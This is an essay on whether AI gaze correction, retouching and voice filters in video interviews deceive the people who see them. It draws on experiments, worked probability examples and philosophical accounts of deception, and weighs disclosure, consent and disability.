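Two experiments on eye contact in video interviews reached opposite conclusions. In *Off-camera gaze decreases evaluation scores in a simulated online job interview*, Shinya, Yamane and colleagues (2024) filmed 12 Japanese university students giving the same prepared answers twice, first looking into the camera and then at the screen below it. They also made a sound-only version. They asked 38 full-time workers to imagine they were managers conducting first-round interviews and to rate one version of each student.

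Students who looked at the screen, and so seemed to look away from the evaluators, scored much lower on every measure than students who looked into the camera. The difference in hireability was 1.16 standard deviations, which is very large given that the answers were the same. Students who looked at the screen also scored lower than students whom the evaluators could only hear, but looking into the camera brought no reliable advantage over sound alone.

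*Investigating the Effects of Simulated Eye Contact in Video Call Interviews* (2025) reports that simulated eye contact made little difference to participants' evaluations in either of two studies. In the first, participants conducted a mock interview with someone who was working with the researchers and who simulated eye contact half the time by looking at the camera. In the second, people with interviewing experience evaluated recorded interviews, half of which included simulated eye contact.

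The angle may explain part of the disagreement. A typical student in Japan had a gaze 4.8 degrees below horizontal when looking at the camera and 25.6 degrees below when looking at the screen. That drop of about 21 degrees is more than twice the 9.5 degrees in the interview example, and far more than the few degrees that viewers accepted as eye contact in the experiment by Gao and colleagues. The students were also told not to gesture or change their expressions, so the evaluators had little else to look at, whereas a mock interview with a live conversation gives them more to judge.

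Neither experiment involved gaze-correction software, so both are indirect evidence about it. If the software works as well as actually looking at the camera, the Japanese results suggest that it would mainly spare the applicant a penalty. When the penalty is due to the camera's position, removing the penalty makes the interview fairer. But the software would also spare an applicant who was reading from a script, and *Investigating the Effects of Simulated Eye Contact* warns that such software can be deceptive.

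Some experimental systems convey the real direction of a person's gaze instead. Nguyen and a colleague found that people meeting remotely through such a system could reach the same level of trust as people meeting in person, according to *A multidimensional measurement of photorealistic avatar quality of experience* (2024). Participants in those remote meetings could see when someone looked away. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's latest AI lets you maintain uncanny valley levels of eye contact*, by contrast, describes NVIDIA's feature as a way to look attentive whether or not the user is paying attention.

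### How much eye contact tells the interviewer

A simple calculation shows what could happen to eye contact as evidence if many people used such software. The numbers are invented. Suppose that half of all applicants are attentive, that attentive applicants show eye contact 80% of the time, and that inattentive ones show it 30% of the time. An interviewer looks up at a random moment and sees eye contact. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this applicant is attentive is

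(0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 73%.

Seeing eye contact has raised the interviewer's estimate from 50% to 73%. Now suppose that half of the attentive applicants and half of the inattentive ones use correction that always shows eye contact. Attentive applicants then show it 90% of the time, because half of them always do and the other half do 80% of the time. For inattentive applicants the figure rises to 65%. The same calculation gives

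(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 0.45 ÷ 0.775 ≈ 58%.

The more people use the software, the less eye contact reveals:

| Share of applicants using correction | Chance that someone showing eye contact is attentive |
|---|---|
| None | 73% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 90% | 51% |
| All | 50% |

An interviewer who has never heard of gaze correction will keep putting the chance that an applicant is attentive at 73% when it is 58%. Across all applicants, this interviewer's estimates would average 61%, although only half of them are attentive. An interviewer who knows how common the software is won't make that mistake, but will learn less from looking at any applicant.

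Applicants who don't use correction are also worse off. Their eye contact is real, yet a well-informed interviewer who sees it can put the estimate at only 58%. When they look away, the estimate falls to 22%, just as it would if nobody used the software, because only people without it ever seem to look away.

Reliable disclosure would solve much of this problem. If a notice marked every applicant who used correction and nobody else, eye contact from an unmarked applicant would again mean a 73% chance of attention. For a marked applicant, the interviewer's estimate would stay at 50%, and the interviewer would have to judge by something else, such as whether the answers fit the questions. The notice wouldn't count against anyone, because in this example attentive and inattentive applicants use the software equally often.

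That assumption matters a great deal. Suppose instead that 80% of inattentive applicants use correction but only 20% of attentive ones do. Without disclosure, an applicant who shows eye contact has a 49% chance of being attentive, so eye contact is almost worthless as a signal. With disclosure, the chance is 91% for an unmarked applicant who shows eye contact and only 20% for a marked one. The notice is now very informative, but it disadvantages an attentive applicant who only wanted to compensate for a badly placed camera. Whether disclosure is fair to users therefore depends partly on who uses the software and why, which none of these experiments measured.

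The calculation also assumes that eye contact was evidence of attention before correction. If the camera sits so high that attentive applicants seem to make eye contact only 30% of the time, the same as inattentive ones, then eye contact is no evidence of attention even without the software, so correcting it removes no information. A tool that corrected only for the camera angle and left glances at notes visible could make eye contact more informative.

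### Which harms have evidence behind them

The loss of trust in the mixed clips has a different cause from the problem in the calculation. Participants could recognize the avatars, and they trusted them less. Gaze correction makes eye contact less informative because recipients can't see that it is on. The experiment therefore doesn't confirm the calculation, and it remains a conjecture that interviewers will stop trusting eye contact as the software spreads. To test this, researchers would need to tell interviewers how common correction is and measure whether they give eye contact less weight.

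The better-supported harm to the interviewer is a mistaken impression. In both the speed-dating and beauty-filter experiments, people formed a different opinion of someone whose face had been altered without knowing about the alteration. It is less certain how far this applies to hiding the signs of a cold, because light smoothing changes a face much less than the beauty filter in those photographs did, and an interview gives the interviewer far more information.

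An unaltered call can also mislead the interviewer. The students in Japan lost points for looking at the screen. Accidental glitches can affect parole decisions and trust in online medical advice, according to research that Nature Asia summarises. A fair test would therefore compare the altered picture with the one the applicant's equipment would otherwise have sent, which may itself be unfair to the applicant.

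These experiments did not involve actual hiring or measure job performance. An interviewer who overestimates an applicant's attention by a few points may still choose the right person, particularly if their answers were good. Altered signals may plausibly lead employers to hire worse candidates, but this is also a conjecture so far.

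## Deciding whether the alteration deceives

An interviewer can form a wrong impression of an applicant without anyone having deceived them. The Japanese students who looked at the screen seemed inattentive because of where the camera was, and none of them was trying to mislead the evaluators. Calling an alteration deceptive therefore requires a definition of deceiving as well as evidence that the alteration changes opinions. Philosophers disagree about that definition on several points that affect live alteration.

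### Lying, deceiving and misleading

The applicant in the interview example told no lies. On the most widely accepted definition, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. Someone who wears a wig or fakes a smile or a limp makes no statement and so does not lie, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008). But people can deceive without making a statement, for example by packing a bag so that a thief thinks they are leaving on holiday. A speaker can also deceive by saying something true in a fake accent.

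Traditionally, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. By this definition, an applicant whose corrected gaze doesn't fool the interviewer has only tried to deceive.

Philosophers have amended this definition in several ways. Thomas Carson considers a version that includes causing someone to persist in a false belief. Many interviewers already assume that applicants are speaking without notes, and gaze correction hides the glance that would have shown them otherwise. Another version requires the deceiver to bring about the evidence that the other person relies on. Under this version, writing a book that argues for vampires in England to fool someone would be deception, but getting them to read an existing one would not. An applicant who uses software to redraw their eyes easily meets this requirement.

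Chisholm and Feehan (1977) proposed the broadest definition. On their account, a person can deceive by commission, which means causing a change in what someone believes, or by omission, which means allowing it. They also include cases where someone merely loses a true belief or never acquires it. A video interview could supply examples of each:

| Effect on the interviewer | The applicant causes it | The applicant allows it |
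|---|---|---|
| Gains a false belief | Turns on gaze correction, so that reading looks like eye contact | Notices that the correction was on by default and leaves it on |
| Keeps a false belief | Hides the glance that would have revealed the notes | Accepts praise for managing without notes |
| Loses a true belief | Looks so steady that the interviewer dismisses an earlier, correct suspicion | Hears the interviewer dismiss the suspicion and says nothing |
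| Never gains a true belief | Hides a cold with retouching | Has a cold that the camera doesn't show and doesn't mention it |

Few people would say that an applicant who doesn't mention a cold is deceiving the interviewer. Critics of the broad definition argue that keeping someone ignorant is different from deceiving them, just as not knowing the capital of Estonia is different from thinking it is Riga. This objection fits a blurred background well, because the interviewer knows the room is hidden. It fits retouching less well, because software can't leave a blank where the applicant's skin should be. To hide a red nose, it has to show a healthy one. The National Academies' *In the Mind's Eye* (1991) calls hiding information dissimulation and putting out false information simulation. A background blur only does the first, whereas retouching does both.

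According to the same book, people are more likely to attach moral significance to deception by commission than by omission. An applicant who doesn't disclose retouching has turned on software that changes every picture the interviewer sees, though they may think of it as merely something they didn't mention.

### When the sender foresees a false belief but does not want it

Suppose the applicant turns on gaze correction only to compensate for the camera's position, knowing it will also hide their glances at notes. Chisholm and Feehan would count this as deception if the interviewer ends up with a false belief, because they think people can deceive unintentionally. *The relationship between self-deception and other-deception* (Wehofsits, 2023) reports that most authors require a conscious intention to deceive, and that many call unintentional cases "misleading" instead.

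Krstić (2023), in *Lying*, takes a middle position by including "oblique" intentions among intentions to deceive. In the usual sense, people obliquely intend the consequences they foresee but do not aim at. On this view, an applicant who knows that the correction will hide the notes may be deceiving the interviewer, while one who has never thought about it is not.

Krstić (2025), in *Deception and Self-Deception*, goes further and does not require intention. Something deceives if its function is to mislead and it does mislead. A snake that plays dead can therefore deceive a predator. Requiring a function excludes accidents and mistakes, such as a frozen video that happens to show the applicant looking at the camera, or a date that the applicant misremembers.

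Krstić gives the example of women in Renaissance Venice who used belladonna extract to enlarge their pupils and look more beautiful. Pupils also widen when people look at someone they find sexually attractive. Krstić argues that the women looked beautiful because observers got a false impression of arousal. The women did not know why large pupils were attractive, so they could not have intended to give that impression, but Krstić still considers it deception.

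Many users of gaze correction may similarly want to look engaging without thinking about how the effect works. On Krstić's account, they deceive if they look engaging because the recipient believes something false, such as that they are making eye contact when they are reading. The disadvantage of this account is its breadth. Krstić also counts make-up as deceptive if it is so subtle that the wearer seems to have none and its function is to create false beliefs about appearance or age. If so much ordinary grooming is deceptive, people need another criterion for deciding which alterations to disclose.

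Philosophers don't have to agree on what counts as deception before a decision is made about disclosure, because the interviewer has the same false belief either way. *Departing from interpersonal models and related issues*, in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that people are often rightly held responsible for deceiving unintentionally when they should have taken more care. It therefore helps to ask whether the sender wanted the false belief, foresaw it, should have foreseen it or could not have. Someone who doesn't know that FaceTime is correcting their gaze can hardly foresee the effects, but Apple chose the default and could have foreseen them.

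### Impressions people give and give off

The sociologist Erving Goffman explained why altered gaze or tone can be more persuasive than a false statement. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), he distinguishes the expressions people give from those they give off. People give expressions mainly in words, to convey the words' accepted meaning. They give off expressions through behaviour that others take as a sign of what they really think or feel. People can misinform others with either kind of expression, and Goffman calls this "deceit" when they use expressions given and "feigning" when they use expressions given off.

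This resembles Donath's distinction between signals and evidence, but Goffman also describes how observers use one kind of expression to check the other. Observers know that people like to present themselves favourably, so they check what a person can easily control, chiefly words, against behaviour that seems beyond the person's control. When an applicant claims to stay calm with angry customers, an interviewer might listen for a tremor in the applicant's voice. If software removes the tremor, the interviewer has a false reason to believe the claim.

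Goffman expected people to exploit these checks, and described the result as a potentially endless "information game" of concealment and discovery. An interviewer who meets someone in person at least knows what kinds of acting are possible, but on a call with an undisclosed filter, they may not know that the usual checks no longer work.

### Five questions

The definitions and Goffman's distinction suggest five questions, which are easiest to answer in this order:

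1. **What does the recipient come to believe?** The answer should be something that can be true or false, such as "the applicant is answering without notes". "A good impression" is too vague.
2. **Is the belief false?** The comparison should be with the facts, since the unaltered camera picture may also be misleading.
3. **Did the alteration cause the belief?** To answer this, imagine the same call with the effect off. Helping a false belief to survive counts as causing it.
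4. **Did the sender intend or foresee the belief?** If not, it is worth asking whether they should have foreseen it.
5. **Would the recipient have discounted it?** A recipient who allows for the effect may not end up believing anything false.

If the belief the recipient forms is true, or they would have held it anyway, the alteration has not deceived them about that matter, though the sender may still owe them an explanation for other reasons. If the alteration causes a false belief that the recipient does not discount, it at least misleads them. If the sender also intended that belief, nearly everyone would call it deception. Philosophers disagree about whether it is deception when the sender only foresaw the belief or never considered it.

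The fifth question partly repeats the first, because recipients who fully discount an effect never form the false belief. But senders and tool makers can't know what a particular recipient believes, so they can only start with what most people would believe and then ask whether this recipient knows better. Disclosure works by changing the answer to the fifth question. Some definitions of lying require that no warning was given. One quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes lying as a deliberate attempt, "without forewarning", to create a belief that the communicator considers untrue.

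### The same tool can inform or deceive

NVIDIA has promoted gaze correction for two very different uses. In *NVIDIA Broadcast 1.4 Adds Eye Contact and Vignette Effects*, Delgado (2023) recommends it to people who want to record themselves while reading notes or a script. Delgado also promises that presenters on video calls will look at the eyes of the person they are speaking with.

If a presenter is looking at the listener's face on the screen, gaze correction leads the listener to believe, correctly, that the presenter is looking at them. Without it, the camera angle might suggest otherwise, so the altered picture is truer than the original. If the presenter is reading a script, the listener may wrongly believe that the presenter is looking at them and speaking freely. Viewers of a polished product video probably assume there is a script, as they do with a newsreader, but an interviewer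 who asks about a difficult day in a previous job probably doesn't expect the candidate to read the answer.

The choice of setting can also be evidence of the sender's intent. Microsoft's *When to use Windows Studio Effects* recommends the teleprompter setting for presenting or reading from notes, so an applicant who selects it for an interview probably intends to hide that they are reading, but one who left it on after a presentation may not.

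Sometimes an altered image leads the recipient to a true conclusion. Suppose the applicant looks down to write out the interviewer's question, and the software shows eye contact. The interviewer correctly concludes that the applicant is paying attention, despite being wrong about where the applicant is looking. Without the alteration, the interviewer might have thought the applicant was distracted. If the interviewer cares only about attention, the alteration has made their judgement more accurate.

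Retouching can likewise correct a false impression or create one. Lightening the area under a person's eyes corrects for shadows cast by a ceiling lamp, but hides tiredness if the person has not slept. Hiding tiredness matters little on a call about a budget, but much more when a manager is checking whether a driver is fit for a night shift.

Software that makes a voice sound calmer can help a speaker whose voice shakes because of a medical condition, by keeping listeners from mistaking the tremor for nerves. But if a nervous applicant uses the same software in an interview for a job answering emergency calls, the interviewer may falsely conclude that the applicant stays calm under pressure. The applicant intends that conclusion, and the interviewer has no reason to discount it.

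### Make-up, rehearsal and noise removal

People who defend these tools often compare them with things that almost nobody discloses. Each comparison supports some uses and fails for others.

Make-up is closest to light retouching. Both improve how someone looks, and most people know that a face on a call may be made up or retouched. Employers also judge appearance for poor reasons. Goffman remarked that executives hold their jobs partly because they look like executives. An applicant may reasonably feel entitled to compensate for this, although that doesn't make the interviewer's belief true.

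However, retouching, unlike make-up, disappears when the user meets someone in person. Software can also reshape a face in ways that make-up can't, and it can make someone who is reading appear to look at the interviewer. And if Krstić is right about subtle make-up, make-up can deceive too, so retouching may be no worse than make-up and still sometimes deceive.

People also change how they come across by rehearsing a smile or training their voice. Nadia Guerouaou, a neuroscientist who studies voice filters, asks whether changing a voice by computer is ethically different from changing it through coaching (IRCAM's *Clones, Filters, and Fakes... Ethics and AI*). The answer depends on what the other person infers. Someone who takes a smile as a sign of pleasure will be equally wrong whether the smile was rehearsed or added by software. But someone who takes it as a sign that a job applicant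 can be friendly to customers will be right about a rehearsed smile, because the applicant has learned to do it and can do it again at work. An applicant whose smile came from a filter may not have that ability.

Guerouaou also found that participants in her research widely accepted filters that change the emotion in a voice, even when the listener didn't know about them. This is evidence that hidden filters may be socially acceptable for some purposes. The filters could still deceive listeners, because people can find a deception acceptable, as many do with insincere compliments.

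Noise removal is the least troubling of the three because it cuts out sounds like a barking dog or a passing lorry and makes the speaker's words easier to understand. Hancock and colleagues note that people widely accept AI that improves clarity, as in machine translation, but that it is less certain whether they will accept AI that improves self-presentation. A tool that calms the voice changes how the speaker comes across, so the defence of noise removal doesn't apply to it.

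Even noise removal can deceive. If a remote job requires a quiet place to work, the interviewer may treat a quiet background as evidence that the applicant has one. An applicant who uses noise removal to hide a busy household then misleads the employer about something it needs to know.

### Does everyone already know?

A more general defence is that alteration is already a convention or will become one. If everyone knows that people on video calls use filters, recipients will allow for them and nobody will believe anything false.

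Kant called courtesy and hospitality a beautiful illusion that is "not deceptive since everyone knows how it must be taken" (translated by Gregory in *Kant's Duty to Make Virtue Widely Loved*). Similarly, a servant who tells an unwelcome visitor that "Madam is not at home" may deceive nobody, provided both understand it to mean that she doesn't want visitors. People also expect online profiles to be only approximate, according to research that Hancock and colleagues review.

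The argument is convincing when the recipient can use the convention to interpret the particular case. A visitor who knows the phrase can work out what the servant means. Someone who sees a beach behind a colleague in February knows the background is virtual. An applicant's suit doesn't deceive the interviewer about what the applicant wears at home, since nearly everyone dresses up for interviews.

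Gaze correction is different because real and corrected eye contact can look the same, so knowing that the practice exists doesn't reveal who is using it. In the earlier calculation with half of all applicants using correction, a well-informed interviewer who saw eye contact still raised their estimate of the chance that the applicant was paying attention from 50% to 58%. The new estimate is right on average, but it is further from the truth when the applicant is inattentive.

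It is debatable whether such a small shift counts as a false belief. If deception requires the interviewer to be convinced, the applicant has not deceived them. On one account of animal deception that Krstić discusses, a signal need only make something untrue seem more probable, provided the strategy also meets some conditions about how it arose. If correction became a convention that every applicant followed, eye contact would no longer deceive interviewers about attention, because it would no longer be evidence of attention.

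Krstić also considers the objection that everyone knows a job interview is a performance. Nobody thinks an actor who wins an Oscar for playing a killer would be good at killing. But interviewers watch the performance to find out what the applicant is really like. They expect some polish, but an applicant who fakes patience can still mislead them.

The convention argument also depends on what recipients know, and someone would have to measure that. Participants in the speed-dating experiment did not notice the altered smiles even when researchers questioned them. Applicants who turn on a filter to make a better impression presumably count on some interviewers not to allow for it. Others may use it only because they fear looking worse than their rivals, which is a better excuse but doesn't change what the interviewer believes.

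### The interview

The table applies the five questions to the interview example. Gaze correction has two rows because the applicant sometimes looks at the interviewer and sometimes at notes beside the screen.

| Alteration | Likely belief | False? | Caused by the tool? | Intended or foreseen? | Would the interviewer discount it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze correction while looking at the interviewer | The applicant is looking at the interviewer | No | Probably | Intended | No need |
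| Gaze correction while reading notes | The applicant is answering without notes | Yes | Yes, if the glances would otherwise show | Foreseen, perhaps intended | Probably not |
| Live retouching | The applicant is well | Yes | Partly | Intended | Partly |
| Accent conversion | Customers will easily understand the applicant | Depends on the job | Yes, if the original accent would raise doubts | Probably intended | Probably not |
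| Thank-you note | The applicant took the trouble to write it | Mostly | Yes | Foreseen | Perhaps |

Retouching that hides a cold misleads the interviewer only if they think about the applicant's health. They may not notice a cold, which critics of the broad definition would call ignorance rather than deception. Even if the interviewer forms a false belief, it is about an illness that will probably be gone before the job starts.

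The converted accent could lead the interviewer to believe that customers will easily understand the applicant. This may be true as long as the applicant can use the converter at work, but it may be false if the job also involves meeting customers in person. The interviewer may also draw a false conclusion about where the applicant grew up, even if the applicant cares only about being understood.

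The thank-you note can express real gratitude and interest, since the applicant read it and agreed with it. It misleads mainly about effort. Goffman observed that people tend to show others only the finished product and, if it took very little effort, to hide that fact. An interviewer who regards such notes as a formality will infer little from this one, but another may take it as a sample of the applicant's writing.

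The clearest case of deception is an applicant using gaze correction while reading notes. The interviewer wrongly believes the applicant is answering without notes, and the applicant could easily have foreseen this. The applicant could avoid it by choosing a setting that leaves sideways glances visible, or by saying at the start that they have notes beside the screen. The interviewer would then know about the notes, even if the applicant never mentioned the software.

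## Deciding what recipients are owed and whose consent counts

Whether a sender should disclose an alteration depends on what the recipient has a claim to know and what the sender would lose by telling them. A sender can mislead a recipient about something that is none of the recipient's business. If retouching makes an interviewer think that an applicant with a cold is well, few people would say that the applicant should have mentioned the cold. A sender can also owe an explanation without deceiving anyone. An applicant who will need accent conversion every day at work should probably tell the employer, even if the interview gave an accurate impression of how customers will hear them.

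### Reasons to tell the recipient

The most direct reason to disclose an alteration is that recipients may rely on the altered signal and decide badly. But people also rely on signals they shouldn't, such as a familiar accent as a sign of competence, and senders have no duty to help them do so. Reliance creates a duty to disclose only if the signal bears on something the recipient has a legitimate reason to know. A rough check is whether the recipient could fairly ask about it aloud. For example, an interviewer can fairly ask whether an applicant is using notes, but not where the applicant's parents grew up.

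Recipients also need to know about some alterations to choose freely. *The shallow of your smile* (Guerouaou, Vaiva and Aucouturier, 2021) describes an experiment in which people posing as patients phoned emergency medical services. When software made the callers' voices sound more dominant, doctors gave them more urgent responses. The doctors thought they were reacting to a more serious medical problem, so they had no reason to correct for the voice. In a real emergency service, this mistake might send an ambulance to the wrong person.

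A caller who uses software to sound commanding has chosen to influence the doctor in a way the doctor would reject. People with naturally commanding voices have the same advantage, but they didn't choose it and nobody blames them for it. One test is whether the alteration would still influence the recipient if they knew about it. A doctor who learned that software had produced the commanding tone would ignore it and ask about symptoms. However, disclosure can also change a recipient's mind for bad reasons, as when an interviewer marks an applicant down after learning that software has hidden a foreign accent. The test therefore supports disclosure only where the recipient would have a good reason to change their mind.

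Fairness is another reason to disclose when the two people are competing. Negotiators who fake anger get better prices, according to research that Guerouaou and colleagues cite, and software could let one side sound angry or certain at will. One side may already have an advantage from years of coaching, and filters might reduce that inequality if everyone could get them. But NVIDIA's gaze correction required a fairly powerful graphics card when it came out (Dataconomy, 2023). Disclosure lets the other side discount what they hear or propose that both sides turn their filters off, though it doesn't give them the tool.

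### Reasons to leave it to the sender

People generally decide for themselves how to look and don't have to explain their choices. Altering their appearance can also make it easier for them to be open. *Assembling, Breaking, and Refusing the Mask* (2026), a study of livestreamers, cites earlier findings that people sometimes express themselves more candidly through a mediated identity. This is a good argument for allowing filters but a weaker one for hiding them, because control over one's face doesn't include control over what other people believe about one's health or attention.

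Letting people use filters can also put pressure on others to use them. The livestreaming study notes that beauty filters can reproduce standardised and racialised ideals of beauty. Guerouaou and colleagues expect similar pressure on how people express emotion. Nobody blames a speaker for a nervous voice today, but if software could remove the nerves, colleagues might ask "why didn't you put stress-control on?" Disclosure could reduce this pressure a little by showing people that some of the calm voices they hear are artificial.

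Privacy is a stronger objection, because a notice about an alteration may reveal what the alteration hides. One reply is that the notice can name the change without giving the personal details behind it. In *Anonymization of Voices in Spaces for Civic Dialogue* (2024), listeners heard stories about subjects such as police brutality and housing, and were told that software had altered the voice to hide the speaker's identity. They still didn't learn who was speaking.

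This works less well when only one group of people has much use for the tool. About 1% of Americans stammer, according to an estimate that Perez, Newman and Walmer (2025) cite in *Acknowledging a Stutter Affects the Impression One Makes in a Job Interview*. Suppose that 80% of them use software that smooths speech on calls, compared with 2% of everyone else. These two figures are invented. If a notice on the screen reads "speech smoothing on", the chance that the speaker stammers is

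(0.01 × 0.8) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) = 0.008 ÷ 0.0278 ≈ 29%.

The notice raised the chance from 1% to 29%. If it read "voice effects on" instead, and 30% of everyone else used some voice effect, the chance would be only 2.6%. The vaguer notice protects the speaker much better, but the recipient learns less about what the software has changed.

Some senders alter a signal to escape prejudice. Guerouaou and colleagues give the example of an online interview in which software masks the applicant's sex, accent or ethnicity. The recruiter loses information, but mostly the kind they might have misused, so the decision may improve. Critics can reply that the applicant will still meet the prejudice on the first day of work. That is a reason to change how employers hire, but forcing the applicant to disclose wouldn't change it. An interview platform could instead alter every applicant's voice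 and tell recruiters so, without revealing anything about a particular applicant.

### When disclosure would reveal a disability

Eye contact can be uncomfortable for some autistic people, who may then look disengaged when they are not (IFLScience). Dataconomy quotes an autistic user who tried NVIDIA's gaze correction feature and wished he had it in real life. For him, it may prevent a false impression, and having to disclose it could bring that impression back or prompt questions about why he uses it.

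Some people argue that openness would help, and there is evidence for this from research on stammering. Perez and colleagues showed students two short mock job interviews on video. In one, an actor playing the applicant stammered. For about half of the students, that applicant began with "Just to let you know I have a stutter." The students rated each applicant on a seven-point scale, and the table shows the averages for the 53 students who did not stammer.

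| | Fluent applicant | Applicant who stammered |
|---|---|---|
| Stammer not mentioned | 5.71 | 4.38 |
| Stammer mentioned | 5.02 | 5.08 |

Mentioning the stammer eliminated the gap, but only about half of the change came from higher ratings for the applicant who stammered. The rest came from lower ratings for the fluent applicant, who had said nothing different. On the students' ratings of how likely they would be to offer the job, the applicant who stammered rose from 4.38 to 4.67, while the fluent applicant fell from 5.66 to 4.80. With so few students, much of this may be chance. The study supports telling people who stammer that openness might help them, but it is too weak to justify requiring them to be open.

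Earlier studies of mentioning a stammer had mixed results. How people mention it also seems to matter. Listeners responded better to a plain statement than to an apology, and an apology did no better than silence in one study reviewed in *CARE Model of Treatment for stuttering*. The evidence for facial differences is less encouraging. Perez and colleagues describe an experiment in which applicants had a scar or a port-wine stain on one cheek, and mentioning it did not affect the impression they made.

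These applicants were also mentioning something the interviewer could already hear or see, whereas someone whose software hides a stammer would reveal the stammer by disclosing the software. *What's Love Got to Do With It?*, an article on stammering and relationships, describes concealment as a way people protect themselves from stigma and discrimination. But *Cripping AI* (2026) argues that speech technology for people who stammer should aim at their comfort and dignity instead of fluency. Both points support letting the speaker decide. Someone may be happy to stammer in front of friends but not an interviewer.

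A disability doesn't excuse creating every false belief, however. An autistic applicant who uses gaze correction while reading prepared answers misleads the interviewer about the notes, just as any other applicant would. The applicant can correct this by mentioning the notes, without mentioning autism or the software.

### Who has to agree?

Requiring the sender's consent is easiest to justify, because the altered picture or voice goes out in the sender's name. FaceTime turns on gaze correction without asking the sender, but a tool maker can easily ask once, before the first call. When a company turns the tool on for its employees, they may know about it but not be free to refuse.

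Recipients usually have a claim to be told about an alteration, which is weaker than a right to refuse it. If every recipient had to agree, one person in a meeting of twenty could make a colleague show an unaltered face, and an interviewer could refuse to let an applicant smooth a stammer. But a recipient can reasonably set conditions when they need the original signal for a legitimate purpose. For example, a doctor judging a patient's breathing can ask the patient to turn off a voice filter.

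When software changes what a listener hears at the listener's own request, as Krisp's listener-side accent conversion does, the listener has consented and isn't deceived. But the speaker also has an interest, because they may not want to be heard in a different accent. That interest is stronger if software removes anger from a customer's voice before it reaches a call-centre worker, because the customer may want the company to know how angry they are. The worker has a good reason to use the filter, but the company should tell the customer about it and make sure the complaint still gets through.

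Recipients may also not want to be told about every alteration. In *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages*, Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues (2025) consider letting each patient choose whether to be told about AI use. They regard this as ethically reasonable but hard to put into practice. A meeting program could offer a similar choice more easily, since it would only have to show or hide a notice.

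### Individual notices, shared rules and silence

With individual notices, each sender discloses their own alterations, which gives recipients the most information because they know whose eye contact or accent to discount. It also exposes individuals to a disclosure penalty, a loss of trust or esteem for having used AI. Someone who honestly announces a filter may suffer this penalty while a colleague who uses the same filter and stays silent does not.

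A meeting-wide rule avoids singling anyone out. The host might write in the invitation that participants may use appearance and voice effects, or ask everyone to turn off gaze correction during a test. In the interview example, the employer could tell all applicants that they may use notes. The interviewer would no longer assume that applicants were answering without notes, and no applicant would have to explain using them.

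But a general permission doesn't identify who is using which tool, so the interviewer can infer less even from real eye contact, as in the earlier calculation. A ban would make eye contact informative again, but it would hurt people who need the tool. The host also has to make the rule, and an applicant is rarely in a position to propose one.

A convention of not disclosing alterations requires nothing of anyone and protects privacy completely, but it is fair only if recipients allow for alterations. Research on written messages suggests that people are slow to do so. Jiaqi Zhu and Andras Molnar found that people who didn't know how a message was produced assumed that a human had written it, according to the University of Michigan. People who often used AI for their own messages were no more likely to suspect it in other people's, PsyPost reports. If the same is true of faces and voices,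 the spread of filters will not by itself create a convention that protects recipients.

For most work meetings, a shared rule is the best starting point, with individual notices for alterations that affect an important decision. Alterations that nobody would use as evidence need no disclosure.

### What people say they accept

Guerouaou and colleagues asked 303 people in France to judge a fictional device called MyVoicePlus, which changed the emotion in a voice in real time. The participants were mostly students, with an average age of about 26. Each read twelve short stories about possible uses. In one, which Guerouaou and Aucouturier translate in *The Ethics of expressive vocal deep-fakes*, a doctor recommends the device to a depressed patient so that relatives will hear a more cheerful voice and spend more time with the patient. In another, a life coach recommends it to a chairman who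 gets nervous when speaking in public.

The researchers varied several factors:

- Half of the stories were about treating a problem and half about enhancing an ability.
- The device reduced anxiety, reduced anger or made the voice sound as if the speaker were smiling.
- It changed how others heard the user, how the user heard others, or how users heard themselves.
- About half of the participants imagined using the device themselves. The rest imagined talking to someone who used it.

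For each story, participants rated using the device, then hiding it from other people, and finally hiding it from the user, on a scale from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 9 (totally acceptable).

| What participants judged | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Open use to treat a problem | 6.7 |
| Open use to enhance an ability | 6.2 |
| The user hides it from other people | 6.08 |
| The doctor or coach hides it from the user | 3.3 |

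Participants rated treating anxiety most favourably, at 7.17. They preferred filters that reduced anxiety or anger to those that added a smile, perhaps because people find negative emotions harder to control. Ratings did not differ reliably between participants who imagined being the user and those who imagined being the other person. The first group rated open use 6.43 and the second rated it 6.55.

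Participants were strikingly tolerant of concealment, but they had read that hiding the device would make it considerably more effective, which encouraged that answer. In the original French, they were asked about hiding the device from the people around them, which the published English translation renders as lying to their "entourage". Many people who accept silence might not accept lying when asked directly. The study also did not test a case like the interview example, in which a stranger uses the voice to decide whether to hire someone. One of the researchers, Aucouturier, was scientific adviser to a company that develops voice transformation.

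*Fears about AI-mediated communication are grounded in different expectations* (Purcell, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger studies of text, voice and video tools. In the first, 477 British adults saw weak and strong versions of each tool and rated both open and secret use on a five-point scale. Open use averaged 3.41 and secret use 2.72. In the second, 765 American adults rated only strong versions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Each person saw either tools that announced the use of AI, which averaged 56.87, or tools that did not, which averaged 53.62. This difference could be due to chance.

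People therefore prefer openness when asked to compare it with secrecy, but may hardly think about it otherwise. This could be because secrecy doesn't bother them much, or because people who saw a tool without a notice didn't realize one was missing, just as recipients on a real call wouldn't.

Participants in both studies expected others to use the tools more than they would themselves. In the American study, they rated others' expected use at 71 out of 100 on average and their own at 40. Purcell and colleagues conclude that people overestimate others' use, but they did not measure actual use. Some participants may instead have understated their own future use. Setionago (2026) points out in *Study reveals a double standard in how we view AI-assisted communication* that "others" was vague. It is easier to believe that some other people will use a tool than that a particular person will.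 Still, an applicant who thinks most rivals use filters may feel forced to use one too.

The American participants' expectations of their own use closely followed what they found acceptable. The link was less than half as strong for their expectations of other people's use. Purcell and colleagues take this to mean that people expect others to behave less responsibly. Part of the difference may simply be that people know their own preferences but have to guess at other people's.

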